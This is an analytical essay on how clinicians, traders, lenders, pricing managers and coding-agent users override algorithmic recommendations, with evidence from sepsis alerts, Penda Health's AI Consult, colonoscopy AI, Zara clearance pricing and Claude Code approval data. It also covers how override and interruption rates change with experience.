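Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 alerts are relevant. A careful doctor overrides 940 of the 950 irrelevant alerts and mistakenly overrides 5 of the relevant ones, for an override rate of 94.5%. A careless doctor overrides the same share of alerts without considering their content, and so overrides about 898 of the irrelevant ones and 47 of the relevant ones. Their catch rates, or the shares of irrelevant alerts they override, are also similar, at 99% and 94.5%, because anyone who overrides nearly all alerts will override nearly all of the irrelevant ones. Only the false override rate, or the share of relevant alerts overridden,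 clearly distinguishes them, at 10% for the careful doctor and about 94% for the careless one.

A rising override rate can mislead in the same way. If the careless doctor used to click past 85% of alerts, the rate has since risen by almost ten points, which a manager could mistake for better judgment. But the doctor now misses 47 of the 50 relevant warnings, up from 42 or 43.

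## Diagnostic AI, acceptance and the loss of unaided skill

Fixed rules generate the allergy alerts that clinicians override so often. Hospitals and clinics increasingly also use models trained on many past cases or, for language models, on huge amounts of text. If these models give more relevant advice, clinicians should override it less, and with good reason. But clinicians who rely on a tool for part of their thinking may also become less able to notice the tool's mistakes.

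### From fixed rules to learned models

Warnings about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs early antibiotics, illustrate the difference. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes an American hospital where a pop-up used to appear whenever a patient met at least two criteria for inflammation throughout the body and one for organ dysfunction. A doctor could check the alert in seconds by looking at the same few measurements. The hospital then switched to the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a model from Johns Hopkins University that calculates a risk score from test results, vital signs, clinical notes and the patient's history. TREWS lists the main factors behind each alert, but nobody at the bedside can redo the calculation, so a doctor who wants to check the alert has to form an independent opinion of the patient.

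Learned models aren't always more relevant. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of hospital software, identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. The figure fell to 53% on data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, so the model had largely learned to recognise doctors' own suspicions. A doctor who agrees with a model like this may just be agreeing with the colleague who ordered the test. In practice the model missed two-thirds of cases, and staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of its alerts in 2023.

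The second version of Epic's sepsis model has a similar problem with false alarms. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found that only 14.5% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis. When the paper counted each prediction separately, it found about 24 false alerts for each true one.

New versions also make experience with a tool less useful. A clinician who knows when to follow a fixed rule can rely on that knowledge until the rule changes. But a hospital can replace a machine-learning model without changing anything on the screen, and what the clinician knew about the old version's mistakes may no longer apply.

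### Two years of sepsis warnings

Five Johns Hopkins hospitals introduced TREWS, a sepsis alert system, at different times from April 2018. It puts an icon beside the patient's name, and a clinician can open the alert and record whether the patient has sepsis. By March 2020, 1,965 clinicians had responded to alerts and recorded a judgment for 89% of the patients TREWS flagged. They agreed that the patient had sepsis in 38% of those cases, so the override rate was 62%.

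The hospitals also identified sepsis cases afterwards from patients' records, which makes it possible to estimate how good the overrides were.

| | Clinician confirmed sepsis | Clinician dismissed the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Records later indicated sepsis | 5,388 | about 2,200 |
| Records did not indicate sepsis | about 5,260 | about 15,400 |

Clinicians dismissed about 75% of the false alarms (the catch rate) and 29% of the correct alerts (the false override rate). If they had dismissed alerts without looking at the patient, both rates would have been close to 62%.

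The figures probably overstate the clinicians' accuracy, because the retrospective definition of sepsis relied partly on the tests and treatments they had ordered. A doctor who confirmed an alert would then order antibiotics, which made the patient more likely to count as a sepsis case. If the doctor wrongly dismissed the alert, those orders might be missing from the record, making the missed case less likely to be counted.

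Clinicians who had recently responded to a TREWS alert were 22% more likely to respond to the next one within three hours. They were also less likely to dismiss an alert about a patient who did have sepsis. Habituation would produce the opposite pattern, but this may only mean that some clinicians liked the tool and used it more. But clinicians were slower to respond on units that had seen many alerts in the previous day. None of these results tracks individual clinicians from their first month to their last, which is necessary to estimate drift.

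### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, moved from fixed rules to two versions of a language model in about five years. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that Penda introduced rule-based reminders in 2019 and 2020. Within a year, adherence to treatment guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%. But the rules covered only some common conditions and gave little help with the rest of a clinical officer's work.

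In February 2024 Penda added AI Consult, which sent the patient's notes to a language model when the clinician pressed a button. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians used it in 4% of visits at first and 47% eight months later. Clinicians said they had been sceptical, and that training and help from colleagues had made them more confident in the tool. They rated about a third of its responses, nearly always positively.

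Approval didn't always lead to action. Korom and colleagues describe many cases in which clinicians ignored correct, usable advice from this version. Other clinicians never asked for advice because the case looked familiar. A tool that gives advice only on request can't catch mistakes the clinician doesn't suspect, and an override rate based only on requested advice excludes those cases.

The second version, launched in January 2025, checks the notes automatically whenever the clinician finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. A green tick means it found no concerns. A yellow bell signals a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert signals a serious one, which the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing but doesn't have to act on. The software checks again after any change. Penda calls a visit "left in red" if the last check in any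 category was still red, so the left-in-red rate is close to an override rate for the most serious alerts.

From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran in a "shadow mode" that recorded alerts without displaying them, so Penda could see how often clinicians met the software's criteria without its advice. The study covered 39,849 visits.

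| Share of visits | With AI Consult, at the start | With AI Consult, at the end | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check in any category was red | 45% | 35% | 45–50% throughout |
| Left in red | 35–40% | 20% | 35–40% at the start, 40% later |

At the start, the alerts made almost no difference. More than 60% of visits ended without a red alert, whether or not the clinicians could see the alerts. Someone who looked only at the clinicians who could see them might have thought that those clinicians were usually taking the advice.

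Roughly half of the later improvement came from clinicians setting off fewer alerts. If they had left the same proportion of alerts unresolved as before, the fall in initial red alerts from 45% to 35% would have reduced the left-in-red rate from about 37% to 29%. The rest of the fall, to 20%, came from clinicians acting on a larger share of the alerts. The split is approximate because a check that starts green can turn red later in the visit.

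### The coaching and its effects

Penda reviewed the red alerts that clinicians ignored in the first month and found most of them sound. In March it began a campaign to get clinicians to act on red alerts. Respected clinicians at each clinic coached their colleagues, and training sessions went through real cases in which someone had acted on a red alert. Managers also sent clinicians their own left-in-red rates and their rank among their peers, which surprised many of them.

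The results can't be attributed to coaching alone. During the first month, Penda had found that alerts often arrived too slowly to be useful, and engineers cut the average delay to under three seconds. Penda also adjusted the alert thresholds and asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit, because some had been writing them after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. The randomised comparison supports the package as a whole but can't separate the effects of each change.

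The effect also varied between clinicians. The clinician at the 10th percentile went from leaving 20% of visits in red to leaving none. At the 90th percentile the rate rose again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had disengaged. A rate of zero isn't necessarily ideal, because a ranking based on unresolved alerts gives clinicians a reason to clear every alert, including the mistaken ones.

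To measure errors, Korom and colleagues had 108 physicians rate the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the coaching period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In the first month the reductions were only about 6% and 4%, and could have been due to chance.

The physicians judged written records, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. Pairs of physicians agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained an error. OpenAI, whose model runs the tool, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

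The ratings also suggest that many overrides were reasonable. The physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of the visits where the diagnosis was left in red, so the clinician's diagnosis was acceptable in more than half. However, 34% of visits with a final green tick for treatment still contained a treatment error, which a clinician who stopped checking when the tick appeared would have missed.

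### The trial of patient outcomes

Four days after that study ended, a separate trial began at 16 Penda clinics to test whether AI Consult improved patients' outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care or suffering harm. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

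After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported that the decrease was not statistically significant. In the raw figures, failure was more common with the tool, so the result depends heavily on the adjustment. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

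The control group may also have performed better than a group that had never used AI. Clinicians across Penda had used the first version in 2024, and some in the control group probably had access to the second version until a few days earlier. If they had learned from the tool, the trial would understate its total effect.

A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The override rate was 23% if partly following the advice counts as adherence, and about 80% if it counts as an override. This ambiguity will often arise with systems that give several pieces of advice at once.

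The panel considered only 284 of the 1,000 decisions clinically justified. Even if all 284 were full or partial departures from the advice, about 65% of the 805 departures were unjustified. The trial added no incentives to follow the tool, so its results are probably closer to ordinary use than those of the coaching campaign. But the figures are totals for 12 weeks and can't show whether clinicians became more or less inclined to ignore alerts.

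Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a baby with a fever and a stuffy nose. A yellow alert about the baby's heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart, and she heard a sign of a congenital defect that she says she would otherwise have missed. Njeri finds the advice helpful about half the time and says the rest is seldom wrong. A clinician can therefore have good reason to disregard correct advice, such as a suggestion to do something she has already done. Counting such cases as false overrides would make her judgment look worse than it is.

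### Experience and disagreement in medical imaging

Doctors who read medical images with AI vary in how often they override it, and their experience affects how often they are right. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images, saw an AI's diagnosis and could then change their own. They disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments and switched to its answer in 79% of those. Professors switched in 66% of their disagreements, senior residents in 84% and junior residents in 80%.

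Switching to the AI's answer was usually the right decision. The final diagnosis was correct in 96% of cases where clinicians accepted the AI's answer and 32% where they rejected it. Professors were right in 11 of their 26 rejections, senior residents in 14 of 30 and junior residents in 8 of 48. Professors trusted their own judgment more often than senior residents did but weren't right more often when they did, although these numbers are small.

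*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study from Singapore, shows that more experienced readers were more often right when they disagreed with the AI about a mammogram. Consultants were right in 45% of these disagreements, senior residents in 37% and junior residents in 33%. A consultant who stands by a first opinion is therefore a better check on the AI than a junior resident who does the same.

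These comparisons are between people at different stages of their careers, so they don't show how a radiologist's response to AI changes over years of use. But they do suggest that if a consultant's unaided reading declined to a junior's level, the consultant could keep overriding the AI just as often, with fewer of the overrides being right.

### Skill loss as a separate mechanism

A person has to do several things to catch an error, and each can fail separately:

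catch rate = chance of looking × chance of recognising the error × chance of acting on it

Habituation makes people less likely to check the advice carefully, skill loss makes them less likely to recognise an error, and deference or fear of blame makes them less likely to speak up about it. Fewer alerts or better incentives may get people to look and to speak up, but someone who can no longer judge the case unaided has no basis for an override, however carefully they look.

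Colonoscopy is a good place to study this, because software now helps with a task that doctors used to do entirely by eye. The doctor, an endoscopist, moves a camera through the bowel and looks for polyps, some of which can become cancerous. The software draws a box on the screen around anything that resembles a polyp. An endoscopist can correct it by dismissing a box or by using the old skill of searching to find a polyp it hasn't marked.

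Suppose the software marks 90 of 100 polyps, and an endoscopist working alone would find 70% of any group of polyps. If the endoscopist accepts every correct box, together they find 97, because the endoscopist finds 7 of the 10 that the software misses. If the endoscopist's unaided rate then falls to 55%, together they still find 95 or 96. A department that always uses the software would hardly notice the change. If the software went down, the endoscopist would find 55 of the 100 polyps instead of 70.

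### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues measured the adenoma detection rate at four Polish centres that had introduced polyp-detection AI. This rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, they looked back at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI. The rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before the centres introduced AI to 22.4% in the three months after, with a plausible range for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

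The researchers told The Hospitalist that the fall appeared in several centres and among most of the endoscopists, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. It was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates. The researchers had not expected this, but chance would produce some of this pattern, since a centre with an unusually high detection rate over three months will tend to have a lower one over the next three.

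The study had no comparison group of centres without AI, so a seasonal change or a general trend could have caused some of the fall. The patients could also have differed, because the centres used the software for only some colonoscopies after they got it. If endoscopists tended to switch it on for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, the unaided group would have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for recorded differences and still found odds of detection about 31% lower after AI arrived, but they couldn't adjust for unrecorded ones. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

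If AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have been searching less thoroughly. They had thousands of colonoscopies behind them and are unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled less across the screen when the software was on. Someone used to waiting for the software to draw a box around a suspected polyp might keep waiting when it is off. That would be more a change of habit than a loss of knowledge, and it should be easier to reverse.

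### Evidence for and against lasting loss

Pedersen and colleagues tested for lasting effects in Norway. Between November 2021 and June 2025, 13 endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
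| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced group while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the beginning. Among the six experienced endoscopists, three declined and three improved.

This doesn't directly contradict the Polish result, because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary and disappear after AI use ends. That would be more reassuring for a department that gives up its software than for one that keeps it, where endoscopists would have to catch the software's misses while the effect was strongest.

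The Norwegian trial was also a weak test of dependence among experts. The software didn't improve the experienced group's results, perhaps because they paid little attention to it, and people who ignore a tool are unlikely to become dependent on it. In the less experienced group, ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill, since an average of 17 months passed between their initial and final colonoscopies without AI. Three of the seven people in this group also performed no more than 25 of these colonoscopies in the final phase.

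Other evidence weighs against a general decline in unaided skill. Pedersen and colleagues discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady after the software was introduced, and endoscopists who already found many adenomas improved faster. Over three years, however, people could also have improved for other reasons. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better on their own than those who had learned without it, but the study had only six endoscopists. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of skill loss from medical AI in just one study, the Polish one.

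The effect may depend on when the advice arrives. A polyp detector marks the screen while the endoscopist is still searching, whereas AI Consult comments after the clinician has written something down, so the Nairobi clinicians had to make their own judgment first. Their initial red alerts fell from 45% to 35%, which looks like learning, and customer-service workers have likewise kept their gains during outages of an AI assistant. But the clinicians may have learned mainly how to write notes that don't trigger alerts. Agweyu and colleagues warn that sustained reliance on the tool could still erode skills.

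Penda could test whether long-term users have learned from the tool or lost skill by moving some of them back to shadow mode, where the software records alerts without showing them. If those clinicians still set off fewer red alerts than colleagues who had never used the tool, and physicians also found fewer errors in their work, they would have learned something lasting. If their errors rose above their own earlier level, they would have lost some of the skill they need to override the tool.

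## Traders, investors and lenders who can overrule a model

In trading, lending and pricing, a model proposes a trade, a credit limit or a price, a person may change it, and a profit or loss follows. A trader who rejects a model's signal can check the price the next day, while a clinician may never find out whether an override was right. This feedback usually comes sooner than a judge's, but it is noisy, because the profit or loss often doesn't reflect how good the decision was.

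In some of these jobs, feedback on overrides is incomplete. A lender doesn't learn whether a refused loan would have been repaid, and a shop manager who cuts a price never learns what the recommended price would have brought in. A trader can score every signal, including those nobody followed, because market prices show what a rejected trade would have earned.

### How long it takes to judge a signal

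Suppose a trader thinks that a new signal is equally likely to be right 52% of the time or to be no better than a coin toss. By Bayes' rule, each correct call multiplies the odds that it is the 52% signal by 0.52 ÷ 0.50, or 1.04, and each wrong call multiplies them by 0.48 ÷ 0.50, or 0.96. If the signal really is right 52% of the time, the average gain in log-odds per trade is

0.52 × ln 1.04 + 0.48 × ln 0.96 ≈ 0.0008

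Going from 50% to 95% confidence requires a gain of 2.94 in log-odds, which takes about 3,700 trades. Distinguishing a tool that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 70% of the time took only about 25 recommendations.

| Accuracy of the signal | Trades needed to tell it from a coin toss | Time at 20 trades a week |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | about 150 | 7 weeks |
| 55% | about 590 | 7 months |
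| 52% | about 3,700 | 3½ years |
| 51% | about 14,700 | 14 years |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they are correct only if each trade is an independent test. If twenty positions all lose money because the market falls one afternoon, those losses should count as closer to one result than to twenty.

A few bad trades should therefore barely change a trader's opinion of a signal. Ten losses in a row should lower the trader's belief that the signal works only from 50% to 40%. Over 100 trades, a 52% signal has about a 31% chance of being wrong more often than right, so a trader who drops signals after a bad month will drop many good ones. Slow drift in override rates should also be read differently, because an attentive trader with a 52% signal might still be learning about its accuracy in the third year, long after the user of a 90% tool should have finished.

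Firms try to shorten the wait by testing signals on past prices, but these tests can mislead. Sury's *Keeping Humans in the Loop* describes students who tested a trading strategy based on a language model. The strategy "predicted" the rise of Nvidia's shares in 2023 almost perfectly because the model was mostly recalling what had happened, and it failed on data from after the model's training cutoff. A trader who believed the first test would have started out with far too much confidence in the signal.

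### Professional traders and fund managers

There is very little evidence on how often professional traders override their models, let alone how the rate changes over a career. Most firms don't publish their override logs, and the best-known comparisons of people with algorithms in finance don't measure override rates.

Harvey, Rattray and colleagues (2017), in *Man vs. Machine*, compared hedge funds over the period from 1996 to 2014, using a database of more than 9,000. In systematic funds a computer carries out fixed rules with little daily intervention, while in discretionary funds people make the daily decisions. After adjustment for common sources of risk, systematic macro funds returned 4.9% a year and discretionary ones 1.6%, but the systematic returns were more than twice as volatile. Among equity funds the returns were 1.1% and 1.2%. Harvey and colleagues conclude that the two approaches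 perform about equally well once volatility is taken into account. (All four had worked for or advised Man Group, which runs systematic funds.)

These figures can't show whether overrides help. The researchers classified a fund as systematic if its description contained "model", "computer" or one of a few similar terms, so a fund whose manager used a model but overruled it every day could have counted as systematic.

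Northern Trust and Robeco have described their overrides, but neither firm gives the number or says how many lost money. Northern Trust's head of quantitative investing told Institutional Investor that portfolio managers' decisions produced a third of the excess returns of one 25-year-old fund strategy. Robeco, a Dutch asset manager, divides the work sensibly: its analysts make a final check of the purchases a credit model proposes, looking only for risks that the model doesn't measure, such as fraud or lawsuits. Both firms have an interest in telling clients that their managers are worth their fees.

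Better field data exist for private investors, trade creditors, and people who set prices for hotels and shops. Their work differs from a professional trader's, but they could also overrule a model when real money was at stake.

### Investors who react to last month's defaults

Ge, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Robot Interaction*, followed 4,374 investors on a Chinese peer-to-peer lending platform from January 2015 to June 2016. In April 2015 the platform launched a free robo-adviser, a program that automatically chose loans and bid on them once investors had told it how much to invest and how much risk to take. Investors could switch it off at any time and choose loans by hand, so an override here means taking over from the program rather than rejecting a particular recommendation.

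Investors used the robo-adviser less after it had a bad month. The regression implies that when the number of defaults among an investor's robo-chosen loans doubled, the program's share of that investor's bids fell by about one percentage point the following month. When defaults among hand-picked loans doubled, the program's share rose by nearly two points. Robo defaults from two months earlier had no detectable effect. (The paper's text describes a much larger response, but it treats a change in the logarithm of defaults as if it were a 1% change.)

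The platform's monthly report probably made these reactions less sensible. It gave the number of defaults but not the default rate. An investor who let the program make 100 loans instead of 50 would eventually see about twice as many defaults on its loans, even if the program was as accurate as before. The defaults also came from loans made in various earlier months, so they were a poor guide to how well the program was currently choosing loans.

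Investors who made the largest changes in their use of the robo-adviser earned lower returns, whether they had mostly increased or mostly reduced it. Ge and colleagues conclude that it seems better to leave the investing to the algorithm. The same regressions don't fully support this, because investors who used the robo-adviser more also earned less. An average robo share ten points higher was associated with monthly returns about 0.13 percentage points lower, while a swing in the share ten points larger was associated with monthly returns only about 0.02 points lower. The average return was about 1% a month. The study is reasonable evidence against constant switching, but it doesn't show that investors would have made more money by leaving the robo-adviser on.

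Ge and colleagues measured how people responded to recent results, not how their willingness to use the program changed with experience. Robo-advisers made more than half of the platform's bids within a year of the launch, but new users could explain much of that growth.

A program's advantage can also shrink as more people use it. *The Promises and Pitfalls of WealthTech*, a study of a Chinese online lending platform, found that automated bidding beat human investors by a wide margin, partly because it was faster at securing underpriced loans. As automated bidding came to dominate the market, returns fell for its users and everyone else. An investor who saw the program's returns fall might switch it off without realising that choosing loans by hand had become less profitable too.

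### Lenders who know something the model doesn't

Companies that let business customers pay later are lenders too, and many rely on a credit model to decide how much each customer can owe. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran an experiment with 428 such lenders that used Credit2B, a company whose neural network scores customers from 0 to 100 and recommends a credit limit for each. (Costello sat on its advisory board.)

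On November 30, 2018, a random half of the lenders got a slider that let them raise or lower the recommended limit. Lenders could already depart from the recommendation to some extent, and before the experiment the actual loan differed from the recommended limit by 62% on average. But many employers required the Credit2B report before approving a loan, and the slider let lenders change the figure on the report itself. This made overrides easier without giving lenders any new information about their customers.

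The gap between loans and recommendations almost immediately grew by 18% more among lenders with the slider than among the others. Their total lending didn't change detectably. They made many small cuts and fewer large increases, often for customers the model rated as risky.

These overrides seem to have been useful on average. Over the next two months, the share of lending that became overdue fell by 13% more among lenders with the slider, and fewer of their loans went to debt collectors. Almost all of the benefit came from loans to private companies with no social media accounts, which the model had little information about. Lenders with the slider did no better than those without it on loans to public companies or to private companies with social media accounts.

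Customers with many competing suppliers paid less reliably when lenders had the slider. But those lenders' sales orders grew by 68% more, so some may have knowingly accepted a greater risk of late payment to win business. The model predicted only whether customers would pay on time, so an override that looks like a mistake by that standard could still be profitable. Costello and colleagues didn't measure profit. Their data end in February 2019, so they show what happens when overrides become easier but not how lenders' behaviour changes over years.

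*Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment in car lending in which algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex ones. The experiment compared people with an algorithm and didn't measure overrides, but it is a reason not to assume that people add most on difficult cases. Suppliers who deal with the same customers every month learn things that aren't in any database, whereas a car-loan underwriter may know little beyond what is in the application, in which case difficulty only makes mistakes more likely.

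How a lender presents the advice may also matter. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question an AI's recommendations rather than accept them automatically.

### Hotel managers who leave the old price in place

People can also override a recommendation by doing nothing. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) covers about 14 months of room prices at nine hotels that paid a company for pricing advice. The old price stayed in effect until a manager changed it. The recommended price for a given room and date changed about once a week, but managers changed the actual price only about once every 35 days.

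When managers did act, they usually accepted the advice. If a price had matched the recommendation after its previous change, the new price exactly matched the latest recommendation 84% of the time, rising to 95% when the recommendation had moved by more than 10%. An analyst who looked only at price changes would find an override rate of about 16% and conclude that managers trusted the tool, but would miss all the days when managers ignored a new recommendation, perhaps because they hadn't logged in.

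Managers could accept a recommendation with one click, but to set a different price they had to open another screen and type it in. Those who set their own prices changed them by only about 0.72% for every 1% change in the recommendation. Garcia and colleagues argue that these managers expected the recommended changes to be too large, and were probably right. The company had a reason to inflate them, because it benefits when hotels earn more, and a busy manager is more likely to act on a bigger recommended change. The researchers estimate that the algorithm inflated its changes by about 20%, recommending an increase of €12 when its own information justified €10. If a manager then added only €10, a log would record an override, even though the manager had only corrected for the inflation.

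Garcia and colleagues estimate that the managers' decisions reduced the hotels' losses from wrong prices by only 1% to 2% compared with never changing a price. Letting the algorithm set every price would have reduced those losses by 4% to 36%, depending on the hotel. About 80% of the improvement would have come from changing prices more often. Managers apparently had good information of their own but seldom found time to use it, so neglect accounted for more of the losses than poor judgment.

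These estimates depend on a mathematical model of how managers think, since no hotel in the study handed its pricing over to the system. The researchers also chose hotels that already had substantial experience with the system, so the data describe settled habits and can't show whether managers paid more attention when the tool was new.

### Seven seasons of clearance sales at Zara

The longest series comes from Zara, the Spanish fashion chain. During each end-of-season clearance, a manager for each country decides weekly how far to cut the prices of unsold clothes. Zara built software that forecasts demand and recommends the prices that should bring in the most revenue. A 2008 pilot in two countries raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Managers could still choose other prices. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, analysed 374,366 observations from seven clearance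 campaigns between 2010 and 2013.

In the first campaign, managers overrode 39% of the recommendations in countries where Zara owned the shops and 54% in franchise countries, where another firm owned them. Most of these overrides set a lower price than the software recommended. The median recommendation was to keep the price unchanged, while the median decision was to cut it by about 20%.

Zara paid managers in proportion to revenue, so they had good reason to follow advice that would increase it. But for years they had cut prices whenever stock looked unlikely to sell out by the end of the sale, and they seem to have kept doing so. Each extra week a category of clothes would take to sell out raised the probability of an override by about one percentage point. Managers could easily see leftover clothes but not the revenue lost by selling them too cheaply, so a manager who cut a price and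 cleared the shelves could easily conclude that the override had worked.

Workload had opposite effects in the two groups of managers. With each additional price to set within a product group, the probability of an override rose by 2.6 percentage points among managers of Zara's own shops and fell by 1.5 points among franchise managers. Apparently, busier managers in Zara's own shops went back to the old method, while busier franchise managers accepted the software's recommendations.

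Zara then changed the screen twice. In 2011 it added managers' revenue as a share of the original value of their stock, which had no clear effect on adherence. In 2012 it added each manager's own result from the same week of the previous year, so they had something to compare the number with. Adherence in franchise countries then rose by about 9.5 points relative to countries with Zara's own shops, which nearly closed the gap between the two groups.

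Adherence rose most, by 15 points, among the franchise managers who had followed the software least, and fell by almost 5 points among those who had followed it most. Chance alone would have produced some of this pattern, as at the Polish colonoscopy centres. The comparison between the groups is also imperfect, because Zara introduced each change everywhere at once and the managers of its own shops had helped to design the changes. Still, the timing suggests that adherence rose because what managers saw had changed, not because their trust had gradually grown.

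The evidence on the effect of experience is hard to interpret. In the simplest analysis, adherence was 1.3 points higher for each earlier campaign in which a country had used the software, or about 8 points over six campaigns. This could reflect learning, but countries that adopted the software early may also have differed from those that adopted it late. When Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca added separate constants for each country and campaign, the estimate jumped to 27 points per campaign, enough to take a manager from complete rejection to complete adherence in four campaigns. Learning that fast is not believable, and the estimate is probably so high because the constants leave almost no way to separate exposure from calendar time.

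Zara's overrides probably lost money on average. The best evidence is the pilot, which compared the software with the old way of setting prices. Revenue relative to the value of the stock was also higher in late 2013 than in late 2010, after adherence had risen, but fashions and economic conditions had changed too. Even in late 2013, managers overrode more than 30% of recommendations. Some of those overrides may have been worth keeping, because a manager can know about a local holiday or a sudden trend that the software has missed.

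## Users of AI assistants and agents

Zara's managers could accept or override each recommended price with a single decision. An AI agent is an AI system that can act using tools, for example by running code or sending messages, and it may take dozens of actions in response to one request. A programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug can approve each action, approve them all in advance, interrupt the agent while it works, or let it finish and then ask for changes.

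Suppose an agent takes 50 actions over ten turns, where a turn is the work it does before it stops and the user replies. Two of the actions are mistakes, and three users each catch both, a catch rate of 100%. Anna approves actions one at a time and refuses two, so her override rate is 4%. Ben approves everything in advance and interrupts two turns, so his refusal rate is zero and his interruption rate is 20%. Carla also approves everything in advance but asks for two corrections at the end, so both her rates are zero. A user who approved everything in advance and never looked at the result would have the same refusal and interruption rates as Carla.

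The override rate also depends on whether refusals are counted per request or per session. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a newsletter article, puts the approval rate for agents' permission requests at 93%. If a user gets ten requests per session and refuses 7% of requests at random, 52% of sessions contain at least one refusal.

Software can also approve some actions in the user's place. Cursor, a coding tool, offers a mode in which a classifier reviews the actions that fixed rules don't already cover. It blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, and the agent can then try something safer. The agent stops to ask the user something in only about 7% of chats in this mode. The requests that still reach users are probably the doubtful ones, so users may refuse a larger share than before without having become more careful.

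### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the best public data on how supervision changes with experience, drawn from the company's coding agent, Claude Code. By default, the agent asks for permission before each action, but users can choose to approve everything automatically. Among people who signed up after September 19, 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

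Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise, with new users checking each action beforehand and so rarely needing to interrupt, and experienced users letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong.

Experienced users may be watching more closely, and the rise in interruptions is evidence against the idea that they simply walk away. But it doesn't show that they are more attentive. Someone who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing permission, whereas someone who has approved everything in advance has to interrupt. Interruptions would therefore rise with auto-approval even if nobody paid more attention. If users always interrupted 1% of turns in ordinary sessions and 21% in auto-approved ones, doubling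 the share of auto-approved sessions from 20% to 40% would raise the overall rate from 5% to 9%. The real gap is probably smaller, but any gap would explain part of the rise. A better test of attention would compare new and experienced users' interruption rates in auto-approved sessions only.

Longer turns could have a similar effect, because they give the user more to object to. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that a novice's prompt typically set off about five actions and an expert's about 12. If users interrupted 5% of five-action turns and 9% of 12-action turns, the rate per turn would rise even though interruptions per action fell from 1% to 0.75%. This calculation is only an illustration, because an "expert" in that study is someone who knows the subject of the task and may be new to Claude Code.

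### Who reaches 750 sessions

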